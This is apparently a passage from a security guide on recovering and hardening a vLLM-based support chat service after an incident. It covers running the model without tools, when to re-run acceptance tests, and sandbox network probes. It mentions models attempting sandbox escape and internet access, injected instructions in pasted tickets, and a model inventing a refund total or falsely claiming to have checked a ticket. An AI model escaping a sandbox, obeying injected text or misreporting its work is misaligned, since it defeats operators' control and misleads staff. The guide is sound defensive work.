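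Fixing only the immediate cause may leave the service one mistake away from another failure. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The support company can use a simpler safeguard because its refund interpreter never needs the network. The broker can end any session in which the interpreter tries to connect.

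### Running the model without tools

The chat service can usually stay open during the repair. The chat application stops including tool definitions in its requests and discards any that a browser sends. The operator also restarts vLLM without its tool-server option, its demonstration tools and automatic tool calling. Disabling automatic tool calling matters most when the parser is at fault, as in CVE-2025-9141.

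If the incident may have affected vLLM or the chat application, the company should take the whole service offline instead.

Staff can still ask for a draft reply or paste in a ticket for a summary. An injected instruction in the pasted text can distort the answer, but it can't start a program or look up another ticket. The chat application must keep blocking outside images, because loading them could still leak data. Staff should also start new conversations, because old ones may contain the attacker's text.

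The model's instructions should also change to state that no tools are available and that the model should tell the employee when a request needs one. Otherwise it may invent a refund total or claim to have checked a ticket. A notice in the chat window can point staff to the ordinary ticket system and a spreadsheet program.

To confirm that the tools are off, the company asks for a test ticket and checks that neither the broker nor the lookup receives a call.

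### When to test again

An acceptance test describes the system on the day somebody ran it. These changes should trigger a new one:

| Change | Rows to repeat |
|---|---|
| **New vLLM version, parser or plugin** | Parser, permissions per call, tenants |
| **New sandbox image, kernel or container software** | Process rights, mounts, network, name lookups |
| **New firewall rule, proxy entry or internal service** | Network, name lookups, credentials |
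| **New tool, or a changed description or schema** | Parser, permissions per call, and the network and credential rows for that tool |
| **New key, staff role or login system** | Credentials, permissions per call |
| **New department or customer on the service** | Tenants, credentials, mounts |
| **New model or a much larger token budget** | All rows, and the model's own search for gaps |

A new model belongs in the table even if nothing else changes, because it may find a weakness that the previous model missed. The company should also run a test after it installs the patch for a newly disclosed vulnerability in any of these components.

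A sandbox's configuration can change unexpectedly, such as when a cloud provider alters a default or a colleague opens a port for another project. Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The support company can run the network and name-lookup probes whenever it starts a sandbox, before any user's data enters, and discard the sandbox if either probe gets through. These probes take seconds, and because sandboxes start in advance, staff won't notice the delay. The full test takes longer, so running it once a month is more realistic.
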